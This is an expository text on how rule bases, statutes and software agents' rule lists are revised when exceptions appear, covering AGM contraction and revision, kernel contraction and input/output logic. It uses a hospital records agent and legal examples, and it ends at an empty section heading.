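# Revising rule bases when new exceptions appear

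## What changes when an exception is added to a rule base

A rule base is a finite list of written rules about what a person, office or program must, may or must not do. Examples include statutes, hospital privacy policies and the list of prohibitions that a company loads into a software agent. People write these rules in advance, and sooner or later a case turns up in which following one is plainly wrong, so someone has to change them. An *exception* is a kind of case in which a rule's normal result should not hold, and a *patch* is any edit that adds an exception to the rule base. Philosophers of law and logicians have worked on this problem since around 1970, mostly with statutes in mind. Computer scientists came to it separately, through maintaining databases.

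Revising a rule base is difficult mostly because its rules imply conclusions that nobody wrote down. An editor can change only the written rules, but a wrong conclusion often follows from several of them together.

### Two rules in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a software agent to answer requests for medical records. From day 1 its rule base has two entries:

1. An allergy list counts as patient data.
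2. Patient data must not be sent outside the hospital.

On day 5, an ambulance crew treating an unconscious patient asks for the patient's allergy list, and the agent refuses. Staff recognise on day 8 that the refusal was wrong, and on day 10 the hospital adopts a patch. The staff want the agent to be free to send the list in an emergency, with nothing else changed.

The refusal comes from rules 1 and 2 together. Rule 1 forbids nothing and rule 2 does not mention allergy lists, but together they imply that an allergy list must not be sent outside the hospital. That is a *derived* rule, while the two on the list are *explicit*. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the logical work on changing laws, describes a dispute among legal theorists over whether derived rules belong to a legal system. Some include them, while others accept that they bind people but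 exclude them because no authority willed them. The hospital's practical problem is simpler. The derived rule is at fault, but nobody can delete it because it is not on the list.

The two explicit rules also differ in kind. Rule 2 is *regulative*, meaning that it obliges, forbids or permits an action. Rule 1 is *constitutive*, meaning that it defines what counts as what, and so determines which regulative rules apply to a given thing. A change to a constitutive rule can therefore affect many regulative rules. Maranhão and colleagues give the example of a 1994 international treaty on intellectual property that classed software as literary work, which brought source code under the existing rules on copying and distribution. The classification also extended authors' "moral rights" to software, including the right to regret a work and withdraw it, which several countries found undesirable. Brazil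 kept the classification but made most of the moral rights inapplicable to software.

### Four ways to lift the refusal

At least four edits would let the hospital send the list to the ambulance crew. It could drop rule 1, drop rule 2, or narrow rule 2 to "patient data must not be sent outside the hospital, except an allergy list in an emergency". It could also keep both rules, add a rule 3, "an allergy list may be sent outside the hospital in an emergency", and give it priority over rule 2. The edits differ in how they handle other requests.

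| Edit | Allergy list, emergency | Allergy list, no emergency | Other patient data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop rule 1 | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Drop rule 2 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Narrow rule 2 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Override rule 2 with rule 3 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |

Dropping rule 1 would let the list go to an advertiser and also exempt it from any other rules the hospital had about patient data, such as rules on encryption. Dropping rule 2 would open the whole archive. In those two rows, "allowed" means only that no rule forbids sending the list. No rule permits it either, so an agent built to refuse anything without express permission would still refuse.

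Narrowing and overriding both give the answers that the staff wanted, but narrowing writes the exception into rule 2, while overriding leaves rule 2 as it was on day 1, so a reader has to know about rule 3. Lawyers do not always distinguish the two. García Yzaguirre (2023), in *Non-Application and Justified Violation of Norms*, finds that legal theorists use the word "defeasibility" both for reading a norm more narrowly, so that it no longer concerns the case, and for justifying a decision not to apply it.

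Lawmakers face the same choice. Maranhão and colleagues imagine a code in which Brasília is the capital and the federal administration must sit in the capital. The legislature then enacts that the administration must sit in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule does not contradict either old rule on its own, but it contradicts the rule that follows from both, that the administration must sit in Brasília. Lawmakers could give up the rule that the administration must sit in the capital, the rule that makes Brasília the capital, or both, and the new enactment does not determine which.

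Courts have had to choose how to handle police access to messages stored on a phone. Suppose that officers may examine a suspect's property under a search order but need a separate interception order for communications. A stored message can count as both property, because it is data, and communication. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice held in 2014 that a stored WhatsApp conversation was communication, and in 2016 that a stored message exchange was data. Germany's Constitutional Court also treated data stored on a phone as property. As Maranhão and colleagues read *Riley v. California* (2014), a similar case about searches during an arrest, the US Supreme Court instead refined the search power to exclude the digital contents of phones. They judge that this kind of refinement disturbs the surrounding definitions and rules less than reclassifying messages does.

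The wording of the list also matters because two rule bases that give the same answers today can give different answers after the same edit. Suppose a second hospital has rules 1 and 2 and also a separate written ban on sending allergy lists outside. At first, the two hospitals' agents answer every request identically. If both hospitals drop rule 1, the first hospital's agent becomes free to send allergy lists, but the second's does not. Maranhão and colleagues describe a similar case involving an age limit. One code states the limit only through its definition of legal competence, while another repeats the age in a separate prohibition. If the legislature raises the age of competence from 14 to 16, the limit in the first code's prohibition rises too. The second code's prohibition still gives the old age, and lawyers must argue over which age governs.

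### Being valid and having effects

Legal writers call a rule's membership in a system *validity* and its capacity to produce results *efficacy*. A rule can have either without the other. If a government suspends some tenancy laws during a pandemic, those laws remain valid but don't apply. A repealed tax rule is no longer valid, but it may still apply to income from the year before the repeal.

Some norms need more than two periods. *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision* (Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) separates four times for a norm: when it comes into existence, when it is in force, when it can be applied, and when its conclusions hold. Italy's budget law for 2018 illustrates all four. The legislature enacted it on 23 December 2017, and it came into force on 1 January 2018. One paragraph became applicable only on 1 January 2019, and certain tax effects reached back to cases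 from December 2017.

The hospital faces the same questions on a smaller scale. The patch exists from day 10, and the hospital decides whether it also covers the request made on day 5. If it does, the agent's refusal counts as wrong under the amended rules; otherwise, the agent correctly applied the rules in force at the time.

The same word for one of these operations can mean different things in related papers. Maranhão and colleagues use "derogation" for removing a rule from the system, which a legislature may do expressly, by naming the rule, or by implication, by enacting something inconsistent with it. They use "abrogation" for removing a whole statute, usually because a new one replaces it, and "annulment" for cancelling the effects of a valid rule, sometimes from the day of its enactment and sometimes only from the day of the judgment. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, who work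 on legal reasoning by computer, instead distinguish abrogation from annulment by when the cancelled effects occur. For them, annulment cancels all effects, past and future, while abrogation cancels only future effects.

From here on the words have these senses:

- *Derogation* is taking a norm out, wholly or for some cases. Its counterpart in logic is *contraction*, the removal of a statement or norm so that it no longer follows from what remains.
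- *Amendment* is adding a new norm while the conflicting ones give way. Its counterpart in logic is *revision*.
- *Abrogation* ends a rule from some date on, and effects it has already had may stand.
- *Annulment* cancels a rule's effects, past ones included.

### Where the study began

The observation that one removal can have several outcomes started the field. In *Carlos Alchourrón y la Inteligencia Artificial*, Carnota and Rodríguez describe how Carlos Alchourrón, an Argentine philosopher of law, and his colleague Eugenio Bulygin began in the early 1970s to ask what happens to the rest of a legal system when someone removes, or derogates, one of its norms. Alchourrón also asked the logician David Makinson, whom he had met at a talk Makinson gave in Argentina at the end of the 1960s. Makinson first replied that the plurality of outcomes was an unfortunate fact of life and that "logic cannot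 adjudicate between the different possibilities". He later became more hopeful that logic, though unable to pick the outcome, might provide principles that every derogation should satisfy and generate all the candidate outcomes.

In their first joint paper, *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, Alchourrón and Makinson (1981) assumed that some rules in a code rank higher than others and used that ranking to select one result. Suppose the hospital staff want to remove the derived ban on sending allergy lists while keeping as many explicit rules as they can. Two candidates remain, one containing only rule 1 and the other only rule 2. If the hospital ranks rule 2 higher, the second candidate is selected. But because the method keeps or removes whole rules, that candidate still allows the list to be sent to anybody, even when there is no emergency.

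The same paper used rankings to deal with codes that turn out to contradict themselves. Carnota and Rodríguez note that its closing pages suggested a use outside the law, for a computer system that had accidentally taken in inconsistent information and had to keep running safely while someone repaired the fault.

During publication the two men became more aware that their method worked for any set of sentences, not just norms. Their 1982 paper therefore replaced "derogation" with the more general "contraction", and in 1985, with the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, they published the theory now known by their initials, AGM. It became the dominant account of how a body of beliefs should change. Tamargo and colleagues think this generality is a drawback for lawyers. They argue that a theory about plain sentences tracks obligations better than it tracks the norms that produce them, and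 that many different changes to the norms can produce the same change in obligations. The four edits in the hospital are a small example of this.

### What a patch has to achieve

Makinson hoped for general principles, and writers still set requirements for any method of change. Three of these requirements come from the logical tradition, and the others from law and the daily work of keeping a system running.

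After an exception is added, the rule base must give the intended result for the exceptional case. Logicians call this requirement *success*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) records doubts about requiring success for beliefs, since a person may find some claims too implausible to accept on any evidence. Tamargo and colleagues consider the requirement reasonable for norms, because an authority that enacts a rule intends it to take effect.

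A patch should also change little. Maranhão and colleagues describe this as economy, meaning that because information is valuable, an editor should give up only as much of it as the repair needs. Measuring the size of a change is hard. Deleting rule 2 is a smaller edit than adding rule 3 with a statement of priority, but it changes the agent's answer to almost every request.

The revision must leave no *conflict*, meaning two rules that apply to the same case and demand opposite things with nothing to decide between them. Lawyers have standard tie-breakers that favour the rule from the higher authority, the later rule, and the more specific rule, but these can disagree. Maranhão and colleagues describe a new statute that lets private road operators exploit the roadside commercially and an older one that lets electricity companies use it for their lines. If the operator demands a fee, favouring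 the later rule helps the operator and favouring the more specific rule helps the electricity company, and one can even argue about which rule is more specific. The hospital's rule 3 is both later and more specific than rule 2, so a lawyer would apply rule 3 without being told to, but a program needs a written priority or a built-in tie-breaker.

Software engineers would add that a patch should cause no *regressions*, which are cases handled correctly before the patch and wrongly after it. If an advertiser had asked for the allergy list on day 3, the agent would rightly have refused, but after the removal of rule 1 it would comply. Making little change and causing no regressions often go together, but the amount of change depends on everything that follows from the rules, while regressions concern only particular cases with a known right answer. Anyone who records such cases can rerun them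 to check for regressions.

A hospital that has to account for what happened on day 5 needs to know the date from which an exception applies. The AGM theory of belief revision has no explicit representation of time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. It maps a set of sentences and an input to a new set of sentences.

The last demand is speed, which the logical literature has had less reason to discuss. In the example, three days pass after the refusal before anyone recognises the mistake, and two more before the hospital adopts the patch. During those five days, the agent would turn away every other ambulance crew in the same way. Patching faster shortens this period but leaves less time to look for conflicts and regressions.

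### The main views

The oldest approach is to remove or rewrite norms, and the main task is choosing which ones. Other approaches leave the old norm in place and let a stronger rule block it in the exceptional case. Maranhão and colleagues think that a model of legal interpretation has to combine rewriting and blocking, with some way of weighing the values behind the rules. Writers on retroactive law date every rule and every change, so that one can ask what held on day 5 according to the rules as they stood on day 10. In argumentation theory, which studies how arguments attack and defend one another, an exception is a new argument against the old rule's conclusion. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many programs act under shared norms, have worked on revising those norms while the system runs. An algorithm can also try to learn the exception from a record of decisions that went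 wrong. Developers can now ask a language model to draft the change and use a separate checker to accept or reject it.

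## Removing norms: contraction of theories and of belief bases

The oldest view takes the ambulance case as evidence that the hospital's rules imply too much. The hospital should therefore give up enough of them that the remaining rules no longer imply the ban on sending an allergy list in an emergency, and leave the others alone. Alchourrón and Makinson described this operation for legislatures. When a code implies something a legislative body wants to eliminate, the body can reject it, intending also to reject whatever in the code implies it, and keep the remainder. Maranhão and colleagues recount that Alchourrón still defended this view in the 1990s against logics that keep a rule but block its conclusion.

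Derogation in this sense removes a rule so that nothing left in the code implies it. Deleting the rule's text is not always enough. If the second hospital deleted its separate written ban on sending allergy lists, its agent would still refuse to send them, because rules 1 and 2 imply the ban. Alchourrón and Makinson distinguish derogation from simple deletion, which they call abrogation (a different use of the word from the one adopted here). They observe that legislators who amend a statute sometimes mean deletion, sometimes mean derogation, and sometimes leave their intention obscure. The difference matters only when the remaining rules imply the deleted one.

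### Theories and the three operations

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, gave the general form of this idea, the AGM theory. They describe a body of beliefs or rules as a *theory*, a set of sentences K that contains everything that follows from it. Formally, K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all consequences of K. The hospital's theory contains rules 1 and 2, the derived ban on sending allergy lists, and countless weaker sentences such as "patient data must not be sent outside when there is no emergency". Written and derived rules have the same standing in it.

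Three operations can change a theory. Contraction (K − p) and revision (K * p) have the meanings given earlier. *Expansion* (K + p) adds p and everything that then follows, without checking for contradictions.

Expansion has only one possible result, Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction usually has several, so the theory sets conditions, six of them basic, that any acceptable contraction must meet. Gärdenfors had worked these out before the three men began working together.

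| Postulate | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K − p is a theory | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Inclusion | K − p ⊆ K | Contraction adds nothing |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K − p = K | If p did not follow, nothing changes |
| Success | If p is not a logical truth, then p ∉ K − p | p no longer follows |
| Recovery | If p ∈ K, then K ⊆ (K − p) + p | Putting p back restores everything |
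| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K − p = K − q | The wording of p makes no difference |

Two supplementary postulates relate giving up "p and q" to giving up p alone. The eight postulates together exclude some outcomes, but they don't determine whether the hospital should give up rule 1 or rule 2.

### Partial meet contraction

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson also gave a procedure for contraction. It begins with a list of the largest parts of K that do not imply p, called *remainders*. A *selection function* picks one or more remainders, and the new theory consists of the sentences that all the chosen remainders share. The procedure is called "partial meet" because it takes the intersection, or meet, of only some of the remainders.

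In the hospital example, let *a* mean that the requested item is an allergy list, *d* that it is patient data, *e* that there is an emergency, and *n* that the item must not be sent outside. Rule 1 is then a → d and rule 2 is d → n. Together they imply (a ∧ e) → n, which the hospital no longer wants its rules to imply.

With only these four letters in the language, there are two remainders. One keeps all of rule 1 and as much of rule 2 as possible, which is (d ∧ ¬(a ∧ e)) → n. Patient data must not be sent outside, except an allergy list in an emergency. The staff wanted this narrowed rule, and although nobody wrote it, it was in the theory from day 1 as a consequence of rule 2. The other remainder keeps all of rule 2 and weakens rule 1, so that an allergy list in an emergency need not count as patient data. The ambulance crew gets the list either way, but under the second remainder any rule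 about encrypting patient data might stop covering the list during an emergency. If the selection function picks both remainders, the hospital loses the full versions of both rules but keeps the narrowed rule 2.

Intersecting remainders is useful because a single remainder, which gives up as little as possible, can make an exception too narrow. If we add a fifth letter to the language, meaning that today is Tuesday, each remainder lifts the ban for one exact combination of circumstances, and one of them lifts it only on Tuesdays. Contracting to this remainder would satisfy the success postulate, because the general ban on emergency sending no longer follows, but the hospital's agent would still refuse ambulance crews for the rest of the week. A selection function that picks both the Tuesday remainder and its counterpart for other days keeps only what they have in common and so lifts the ban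 on every day. Alchourrón and Makinson's earlier work had concentrated on contractions that yield a single maximal subset, and the 1985 paper widened the class to include contractions that yield smaller ones.

The central result on partial meet contraction is a representation theorem, which shows that an operation satisfies the six basic postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction for some selection function. Anyone who objects to partial meet contraction must therefore reject at least one of the postulates.

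### From contraction to revision

The *Levi identity*, K * p = (K − ¬p) + p, defines revision as contracting K until ¬p no longer follows and then adding p. When the legislature in the Brasília example decides that the federal administration must sit in Rio de Janeiro, it first gives up enough norms that "the administration must not sit in Rio" no longer follows, and then adds the new rule. Conversely, the *Harper identity* defines contraction from revision, as K − p = (K * ¬p) ∩ K.

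The Levi identity works less well for the hospital's patch. "An allergy list may be sent outside in an emergency" becomes (a ∧ e) → ¬n, which in ordinary logic does not contradict rules 1 and 2. There is nothing to contract, so revision adds the sentence to the old theory. The old ban and the new permission then jointly imply ¬(a ∧ e), meaning that no request for an allergy list ever arises in an emergency. The theory becomes inconsistent once an ambulance crew's request for one is added. Staff can avoid this by contracting the ban before they add the permission, but the identity does not require this step, so they have to know to take it. This problem is one reason later writers restated the postulates for conditional norms instead of plain sentences.

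### The dispute over recovery

Recovery has drawn the most criticism of the six postulates. Under recovery, contraction should remove so little that adding the removed sentence back restores the original theory. Formally, K − p must retain "if p, then x" for every x in K. In the hospital example, these conditionals account for much of what contraction preserves. When p is the unwanted ban and x is rule 2, "if p, then x" is logically equivalent to the narrowed rule 2. Any contraction that obeys recovery therefore keeps the ban on sending other patient data, and on sending allergy lists when there is no emergency, whichever remainders the selection function picks.

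The same conditionals can do harm later. Suppose the hospital chose the second remainder, deciding that an allergy list in an emergency does not count as patient data. A year later, a regulator worried about fake ambulance calls forbids sending allergy lists in emergencies. By recovery, adding the ban back restores the whole original theory, including the full rule 1. The allergy list becomes patient data again, with every duty attached to that status, although the regulator said nothing about classification.

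Tamargo and colleagues call contraction perhaps the most controversial AGM operation because of recovery. They add that derogations and repeals all cancel legal effects, but in remarkably different ways. Maranhão and colleagues report that many commentators find recovery undesirable even for theories, where it fits best. They also cite Hans Rott's argument that the AGM approach does not follow any principle of informational economy, which was the original reason for recovery.

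However, the dispute over recovery makes no difference to amendments. The class of revisions that satisfy the six basic revision postulates is the same whether or not the contraction inside the Levi identity satisfies recovery. To revise by p, an editor first contracts by ¬p and then adds p. Recovery requires the contraction to keep sentences of the form "if ¬p, then x", but these follow from p anyway, because p makes their condition false. Two contractions that differ only in such sentences therefore produce the same revision. Recovery still matters when someone derogates a rule without replacing it. It also matters if one uses the two identities to define a revision from a contraction and then a contraction from that revision, because recovery is among the conditions that guarantee getting the first contraction back. Many researchers have nonetheless dropped it.

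### Cutting the written rules

A hospital cannot store an infinite theory, only a list of rules, so a version of contraction that works on lists is closer to what its staff do. Logicians call such a list a *belief base*. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave the standard account of contracting one, called *kernel contraction*, in 1994. Fermé, Saez and Sanz present it as a selection among the sentences that contribute to the unwanted conclusion.

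A *kernel* is a set of written rules that yields the unwanted conclusion but no longer does if any one rule is removed. An *incision function* picks at least one rule from every kernel, and the contraction deletes the picked rules. In the hospital, the only kernel for "an allergy list in an emergency must not be sent" is {rule 1, rule 2}, since neither rule yields the ban alone. The incision function may cut rule 1, rule 2 or both. The second hospital has two kernels, {rule 1, rule 2} and the set containing only its separate ban, so its staff must cut the ban and at least one of the two rules. Listing the kernels before deciding what to delete shows the staff every combination of written rules that produces the refusal.

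What follows from the rules after each kind of contraction differs a good deal. In this table, "free" means only that no ban follows.

| Contraction | Allergy list, no emergency | Other patient data | Does an allergy list count as patient data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, cutting rule 1 | free | banned | no rule settles it |
| Base, cutting rule 2 | free | free | yes |
| Theory, keeping rule 1 | banned | banned | yes |
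| Theory, keeping rule 2 | banned | banned | settled only outside emergencies |

Both base contractions lift the ban on sending allergy lists when there is no emergency, which nobody asked for. Theory contraction avoids this because the theory already contains every possible narrowing of rule 2, so the selection function only has to pick the right one. Maranhão and colleagues describe contracting the base as the most straightforward and safe method, since the result is always part of the original list, but they concede that it sometimes removes too much. It is also easier for a hospital to carry out, because anybody can delete a line. Theory contraction requires someone to draft the narrowed rule and to notice that "except on Tuesdays" is a worse narrowing than "except in an emergency".

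Kernel contractions also satisfy inclusion and success, along with uniformity, which makes the result depend on which parts of the base imply the unwanted sentence. The fourth postulate, *core-retainment*, replaces the earlier safeguard against needless loss. It allows a rule to be deleted only if the rule contributed to the unwanted conclusion, meaning that some part of the base yields the conclusion with that rule added but not without it. Dropping the hospital's rule on staff parking would therefore violate core-retainment, but it allows cutting both rule 1 and rule 2, even though cutting one is enough.

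Recovery fails for bases. If the hospital removes rule 2 and later restores the ban on sending patient data in emergencies, it has rule 1 and that ban but does not regain the general prohibition on sending patient data.

Binnewies, Zhuang and Wang (2015), in *Partial Meet Revision and Contraction in Logic Programs*, found the same failure in logic programs, which are lists of rules that a computer can run. Their contraction satisfies the first four AGM postulates but not recovery, which they replaced with *relevance*, another condition due to Hansson. Relevance is stricter than core-retainment because the part of the base used in the test must include every rule that survived the contraction.

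Their paper also gives a good argument for working with rules one at a time. One program has the fact *a* and the rule "b if a", and another has *a* and *b* as separate facts. The two programs are equivalent in the logic that they use. When both are revised to rule out *a*, an earlier method, which treated each program as a single body of information, still produces *b* in the first program even though the only reason for it is gone. The method of Binnewies and colleagues keeps the rule "b if a" in the first program but no longer produces *b*, while the second program keeps *b* as a fact. A hospital needs the same distinction. If allergy lists must be encrypted only because they are classified as patient data, that duty should lapse when the classification does, but a separately written duty to encrypt them should remain.

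A long list also requires a lot of computation, since finding the largest acceptable subsets means testing combinations of all its rules. Binnewies and colleagues reduce the work by first collecting the rules connected, through shared terms, to the information being changed, and then revising or contracting only those groups. In a hospital, this would leave most of the rulebook out of the calculation, unless a few common terms linked everything together.

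### Choosing the rule that gives way

A selection function or an incision function records a choice but not the reasons for it. The reasons usually come from an ordering of the rules. Alchourrón and colleagues studied selection functions that follow a ranking of the remainders and connected them to the two supplementary postulates. Later work uses *epistemic entrenchment*, an ordering of individual sentences by how reluctant the holder is to give them up. It covers derived sentences as well as written ones, and a consequence never ranks below the sentence that implies it, because giving up the consequence means giving up the sentence too. The narrowed rule 2 can therefore rank above rule 2 and survive its removal.

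The 1981 hierarchies of regulations rank only the written rules, so a method is needed to derive a ranking of sets of rules from them. Alchourrón and Makinson started from the idea that a set of regulations is no more secure than its weakest members. They call one set *strictly more exposed* than another if, for every rule in the second set, the first contains a rule that ranks below it. The remainder to keep is the one that is less exposed than all its rivals. This method lets a judge build the ranking gradually, comparing two regulations at a time and giving a reason for each comparison, instead of choosing between large sets of rules all at once.

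The method is very permissive and, in some cases, oddly weak. If the judge starts with no ranking, she can find one that selects any remainder she likes, so the ranking can justify an outcome only if there are reasons for its comparisons. If she inherits a ranking, the method may fail to choose a remainder even when every rule is already ranked. Suppose a code has a parking rule at the bottom and two contradictory rules above it, one ranked higher than the other. The method cannot choose between the contradictory rules, although one would expect it to keep the higher one. Each remainder consists of the parking rule and one of the contradictory rules, so both have the same weakest member and neither is strictly more exposed. No further comparison can break the tie because every pair of rules is already in order.

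An ordering can also resolve a contradiction without deleting any rules, by a process that Alchourrón and Makinson call *delivery*. The code delivers a verdict if some set of rules implies it and every set of rules implying the opposite is strictly more exposed. On the code with the parking rule, delivery upholds the higher of the two contradictory rules but loses the parking rule. This happens because the contradictory rules together imply everything, including the denial of the parking rule, and both rank above it. In the 1981 paper's example, a contradiction among fundamental laws on the rights of arrested people disables the regulations on pets in public places. The paper's remedy is for the judge to decide first which laws are relevant to the case. Alchourrón and Makinson proved that, for a finite inconsistent code, delivery has exactly the same power as derogating and then selecting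 a remainder.

Lawyers order conflicting norms by rank, recency and specificity. According to Maranhão and colleagues, rank clearly prevails over the other two, but recency and specificity have no settled order. In their example of a dispute over road margins, specificity alone gives no clear answer. The electricity companies' older statute is more specific if one counts kinds of user, since it concerns a single industry. The road operators' statute is more specific if one counts kinds of road, since it concerns only roads under concession. Whether the statutes conflict at all also depends on interpretation, since they do so only if "use" means use free of charge and "commercial exploitation" includes charging the electricity company a fee.

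The criteria have a further limit that the hospital shares. They compare rules that conflict, whereas rules 1 and 2 do not conflict with each other. They cooperate to produce the refusal, and both date from day 1 and come from the same authority. The capital-city example has this structure too. Recency favours the new rule about Rio but leaves open which of the two older rules must go, and each answer has its own costs:

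- If Brasília stays the capital and the duty to sit in the capital goes, a budget rule that pays the capital for housing the administration no longer makes sense.
- If the duty stays and Brasília loses its status, nothing makes Rio the capital, yet naming any other city would produce a new contradiction.
- If both go, the country has no capital in law, and every other rule that mentions the capital becomes uncertain.

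Superior rank also doesn't settle which rule to give up. In another of the survey's examples, one rule makes every industry a free economic activity unless it appears on a list of public services, which does not include aviation. The Aviation Code requires national investors to control airlines. A new constitutional provision then forbids discrimination between national and foreign capital in any free economic activity. The constitution outranks the Aviation Code, but the clash also depends on the rule that classifies aviation as free, and giving up either rule would end it. If the control requirement were deleted, no rule would prohibit foreign control of airlines, but no rule would grant it either. Deleting the classification would take free status from every other industry too, unless someone narrowed it to exclude aviation. Maranhão and colleagues want a logic of normative change to set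 out all such candidates and leave the choice to legal argument about the subject matter.

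## Amending conditional norms in input/output logic

Adding the hospital's emergency permission as a plain sentence led to the absurd conclusion that nobody ever requests an allergy list in an emergency. Ordinary logic allows this because it treats a conditional as equivalent to its contrapositive, so "if an item is patient data, it must not be sent" also means "if an item may be sent, it is not patient data". But relaxing a rule gives a hospital no new information about its records, so reasoning about norms should not use contraposition.

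Stolpe (2010), in *Norm-system revision*, traces the trouble to most norms being neither true nor false. Norwegian law requires shops to close on Sundays unless they sell mainly groceries and have less than a hundred square metres of sales area. That rule holds because the authorities laid it down, and it would be hard to argue that it is true. But a valid inference is usually defined as one that preserves truth, so it is unclear what could follow from such a rule. Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen each noted this difficulty in 1937. One reply is to reason about statements such as "Norwegian law contains this rule", which are true or false. Stolpe finds this circular, because nobody can tell whether the law contains a derived rule without already knowing which rules follow from which.

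Input/output logic, which Makinson and the computer scientist Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, takes a norm to be a pair (c, x), where c is a condition and x is what the norm requires when c holds. Rule 2 becomes (d, ¬s), where d still means that the requested item is patient data, and s means that someone sends it outside the hospital. The system takes facts as input and produces obligations as output. It uses ordinary logic only to determine which conditions the facts meet and what the resulting obligations imply.

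If a code contains both (d ∧ e, ¬s) and (d ∧ e, s), where e again stands for an emergency, its requirements for patient data contradict each other in an emergency. This does not mean that such emergencies never happen. Stolpe considers a result like this a useful warning. Someone can sensibly volunteer for both the fire brigade and the Red Cross rescue service, even though a fire and an avalanche might one day require them to be in two places at once. He calls a code inconsistent only if its requirements are impossible to meet whatever the facts are.

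### Three ways to compute obligations

*Simple-minded output* collects the obligation of every norm whose condition follows from the facts, then adds whatever those obligations imply. In symbols, out₁(R, c) = Cn(R(Cn(c))), where R is the set of norms, c the facts, and R(X) the obligations that R pairs with the conditions in X. If R contains only the norm (d, ¬s) and the facts are d ∧ e, then d follows, so the output includes ¬s.

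*Basic output* also allows reasoning by cases. It contains whatever is in the simple-minded output of every complete description of the situation that fits the facts. Suppose R contains (d ∧ e, ¬s) and (d ∧ ¬e, ¬s), and the agent knows only d. Simple-minded output does not yield ¬s, because neither condition follows from d. Basic output does, because sending is forbidden whether or not there is an emergency.

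*Reusable output* feeds obligations back in as if they were facts. Suppose one norm requires staff to encrypt patient data and another requires them to store the key separately whenever data is encrypted. Given patient data, simple-minded output yields only the duty to encrypt, while reusable output adds the duty to store the key, even if staff have not encrypted the data and there is no key to store. Logicians disagree about whether obligations should chain in this way, and Stolpe, who works with simple-minded output, considers the lack of chaining an advantage. A fourth operation, *basic reusable output*, combines reasoning by cases with chaining.

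### Which operations allow recovery

With pairs in place of sentences, the postulates for changing theories need new versions. Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2016), in *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules*, gave them for any input/output operation, developing a proposal that they had published in 2009. The postulates apply to a set of norms that contains every norm it implies. The six for contraction are the AGM ones with norms in place of sentences. The six for revision are:

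| Postulate | Condition on revision by (c, x) |
|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains every norm it implies |
| Success | (c, x) follows |
| Inclusion | Nothing follows beyond what simply adding (c, x) would give |
| Vacuity | If adding (c, x) does not produce (c, ¬x), revision simply adds it |
| Triviality | (c, ¬x) follows only if it follows from no rules at all |
| Extensionality | Equivalent norms give the same result |

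The first five contraction postulates (closure, inclusion, vacuity, success and recovery) cannot all hold for simple-minded or reusable output, but they can for basic output. The hospital's rule 2 shows why. For simplicity, let the exception cover all patient data in an emergency, so that the norm to remove is (d ∧ e, ¬s). Success requires that this norm no longer follow, so rule 2 must also be removed, because a ban on sending patient data implies a ban on sending it in an emergency. The hospital can keep (d ∧ ¬e, ¬s), the ban for cases without an emergency.

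Recovery requires that adding (d ∧ e, ¬s) back restore the original rule 2, which applies to patient data whether or not anyone knows about an emergency. Simple-minded output does not restore it. When the agent knows only d, the condition d ∧ e does not follow, so adding the norm back leaves the output unchanged. Keeping other parts of the original code would not help. Reusable output fails for the same reason, since a code that began with rule 2 alone has no obligation that could supply the missing fact e. Basic output recovers rule 2 because it allows reasoning by cases, and the ban holds both with and without an emergency.

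Basic output therefore behaves much like theories of plain sentences. In this example, recovery forces a contraction to keep the ban for cases without an emergency, since nothing else could restore that half of rule 2. A hospital that wants this protection has to accept reasoning by cases.

The impossibility does not extend to amendments. Maranhão and colleagues report that the revision postulates are consistent for simple-minded and reusable output too, and that the Levi identity still produces a revision from a contraction that violates recovery. Boella and colleagues found that Hansson's results on belief bases also hold for written lists of norms, so kernel contraction can still be used. However, meeting the success postulate sometimes requires adding rules as well as deleting them. For example, keeping the ban on ordinary sending requires adding (d ∧ ¬e, ¬s) to the list.

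### Derogation and amendment

Stolpe developed his account independently and criticised the 2009 proposal for offering postulates without a construction to test them against. He supplied one, *derogation*, by adapting partial meet contraction to norms. He proved that six postulates characterise this operation exactly under simple-minded output. Four are closure, inclusion, success and extensionality, and two more replace recovery:

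- *Input Dependence*: if removing (c, x) costs the code a norm (b, y), then b follows from c. Only norms with the same condition or a more general one can go.
- *Local Recovery*: if b follows from c, then re-enacting the removed obligation under the condition b restores everything that the code originally required in case b.

Together they keep a change close to the case it concerns. If the hospital derogates the emergency ban and a regulator later re-enacts it, the ban returns for emergencies, but nothing changes for requests in which nobody has established an emergency. To restore rule 2, the regulator has to re-enact the general ban.

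Input Dependence would also cause the hospital a problem, because derogation cannot remove norms with narrower conditions than the norm being removed. "Patient data must not be sent outside in an emergency on a Tuesday" therefore survives, as do the corresponding bans for emergencies on other days or at night. The agent is free to send the data only if it knows nothing except that someone wants patient data in an emergency. If it learns any further detail, it must refuse again. Under basic output, the Tuesday ban and its counterpart for other days cannot both survive, because together they would imply the norm that the hospital removed. That leaves only the earlier problem of choosing between remainders, which can be solved by selecting several of them.

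*Amendment* follows the Levi identity. To add (c, x), one first derogates (c, ¬x) and then adds the new norm. If the hospital decides that staff must send patient data in an emergency, it now has to remove the old ban for emergencies first, which was not required for the plain-sentence permission. Stolpe proved that derogation and amendment can each be defined from the other without loss. But amendment has the same problem as derogation with more specific conditions. The new duty covers emergencies on Tuesdays, where the old ban survives, so the amended code both requires and forbids sending the data then. Stolpe's consistency postulate guarantees a consistent instruction only for the exact condition of the new norm.

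He also found a small flaw in the 2009 revision postulates. Norms that require something trivially true, such as "either send the list or do not", are all equivalent, but their opposites are not, so revising by one can give a different result from revising by another. The extensionality postulate therefore needs a condition that excludes such norms. A hospital would have no reason to enact one, but the flaw shows why it is useful to check postulates against a construction. The 2022 survey by Maranhão and colleagues still states extensionality without this condition.

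### Permissions that make room for themselves

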